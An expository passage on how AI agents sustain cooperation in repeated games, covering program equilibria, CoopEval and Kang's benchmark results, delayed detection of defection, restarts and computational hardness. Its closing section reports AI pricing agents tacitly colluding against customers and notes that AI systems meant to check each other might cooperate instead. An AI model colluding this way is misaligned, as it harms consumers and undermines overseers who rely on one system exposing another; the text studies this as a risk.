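Agents that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate, even in a game they play only once. The simplest program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this is fragile, because independently written programs will rarely be identical. A more robust program cooperates with a probability of 1% and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If two such programs meet, the simulations stop after about 100 levels on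 average, and both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the more robust program cooperates only 1% of the time.

CoopEval includes one game, a two-player Stag Hunt, in which the main difficulty is choosing among equilibria. The models averaged 3.67 out of 5 when they played once and 4.79 when they played repeatedly, so repetition nearly solved the problem for two players. CoopEval didn't test a three-player version.

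### Seeing and punishing a defection

Punishment works only if the other players learn about a defection in time. Suppose one of the construction firms can bid low for n rounds before its rival notices. It then earns 5 instead of 3 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards, so grim trigger deters the firm only if γⁿ is at least 1/2. The minimum γ is 0.5 if noticing takes one round, 0.87 if it takes five, and 0.93 if it takes ten.

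Conitzer writes in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us* that a common assumption is that everyone observes behaviour instantly, and he asks what happens when news has to spread through a network. In 2015, Catherine Moon and Conitzer developed an algorithm that finds the largest group of players who can sustain cooperation in such a network. In their experiments on random networks, small changes in patience or in the benefits of cooperation could shrink this group from everyone to no one, probably because a player who stops cooperating can no longer punish neighbours effectively, which weakens their incentive to cooperate.

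A defector may also escape punishment by leaving. Suppose each firm can abandon its partner after any round and start again with a new one who knows nothing about its past. Under grim trigger, a firm could then repeatedly bid low, collect 5 and leave. New partners can prevent this by both bidding low for two rounds before they start cooperating. A firm that defects and leaves has to go through those two rounds again, which deters it if γ is at least about 0.62. A single round of low bids would not be enough for any γ below 1. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* studies how to find the best equilibrium of this kind for arbitrary games.

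The models tested in CoopEval used records of past behaviour badly. A fuller record should help an agent tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat, yet the models cooperated less when they had one. They readily punished defection, defecting against 80% to 100% of partners who had just defected, but they had difficulty rewarding good behaviour. In the reputation games, they even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

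### How much the hardness results matter

The hardness results are about computing an equilibrium or a harsh enough punishment. They assume that every player sees every action and that one algorithm gives all the players matching strategies. A fast algorithm for every three-player game would therefore not solve the problems of disagreement among agents, delayed information about actions, or unprovoked defection.

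Kang's and CoopEval's games have equilibria that are easy to find, so none of these experiments tests agents in games where every equilibrium is hard to find.

The hardness of computing equilibria may still matter for general-purpose agents, because nobody can choose in advance which games they will meet. Some of those games might involve three or more players with conflicting interests, little to gain from cooperation and no obvious equilibrium to play. In large groups, even the payoff table can be too large to write down.

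Designers can also face computational hardness when they want the best arrangement rather than an acceptable one. In one of Conitzer's examples, two people sit on the same two committees. They can sustain cooperation if each chairs one committee, but not if one person chairs both. Finding the best assignment of roles across many linked games is NP-hard. So is deciding whether players can reach a desired outcome by giving up options step by step, a process Conitzer and Oesterheld compare to disarmament.

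The evidence suggests that computation is rarely the obstacle to cooperation in ordinary social dilemmas. People usually recognize these situations because they already know how cooperation breaks down, and that breakdown is an equilibrium the players can use as a threat. The hardness results matter more in contests among several agents with almost opposed interests.

### Cooperation at the expense of others

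Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may collude and leave society worse off, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of firms whose pricing algorithms learn not to compete. Kang cites research in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without communicating, and evidence that margins rose in some concentrated markets after firms adopted such algorithms.

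Promo, one of Kang's own test games, illustrates the problem. Two firms that play it once both offer a discount. In the repeated game, the cooperative strategies have the firms take turns, so that only one offers a discount in each round, with a two-round price war if either breaks the pattern. When the planning agents knew the payoffs, they followed this arrangement in every scored round. The firms do better than if both offered discounts every round, but customers get half as many discounts.

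Some AI safety proposals also rely on competition between AI systems, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note. If one system is supposed to expose another's mistakes, the designers need to know what would keep the two from cooperating.
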